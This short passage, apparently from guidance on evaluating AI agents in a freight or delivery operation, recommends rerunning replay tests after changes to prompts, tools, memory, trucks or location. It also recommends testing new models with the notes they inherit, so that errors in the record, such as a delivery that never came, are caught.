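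New replays are also needed after a change to the prompts, tools or memory, the introduction of a new type of truck, or a move overseas. The test of a new model should include the notes it will inherit. If the old agent recorded a delivery that never came, the new one may rely on that record, and a test without those notes would miss the error.
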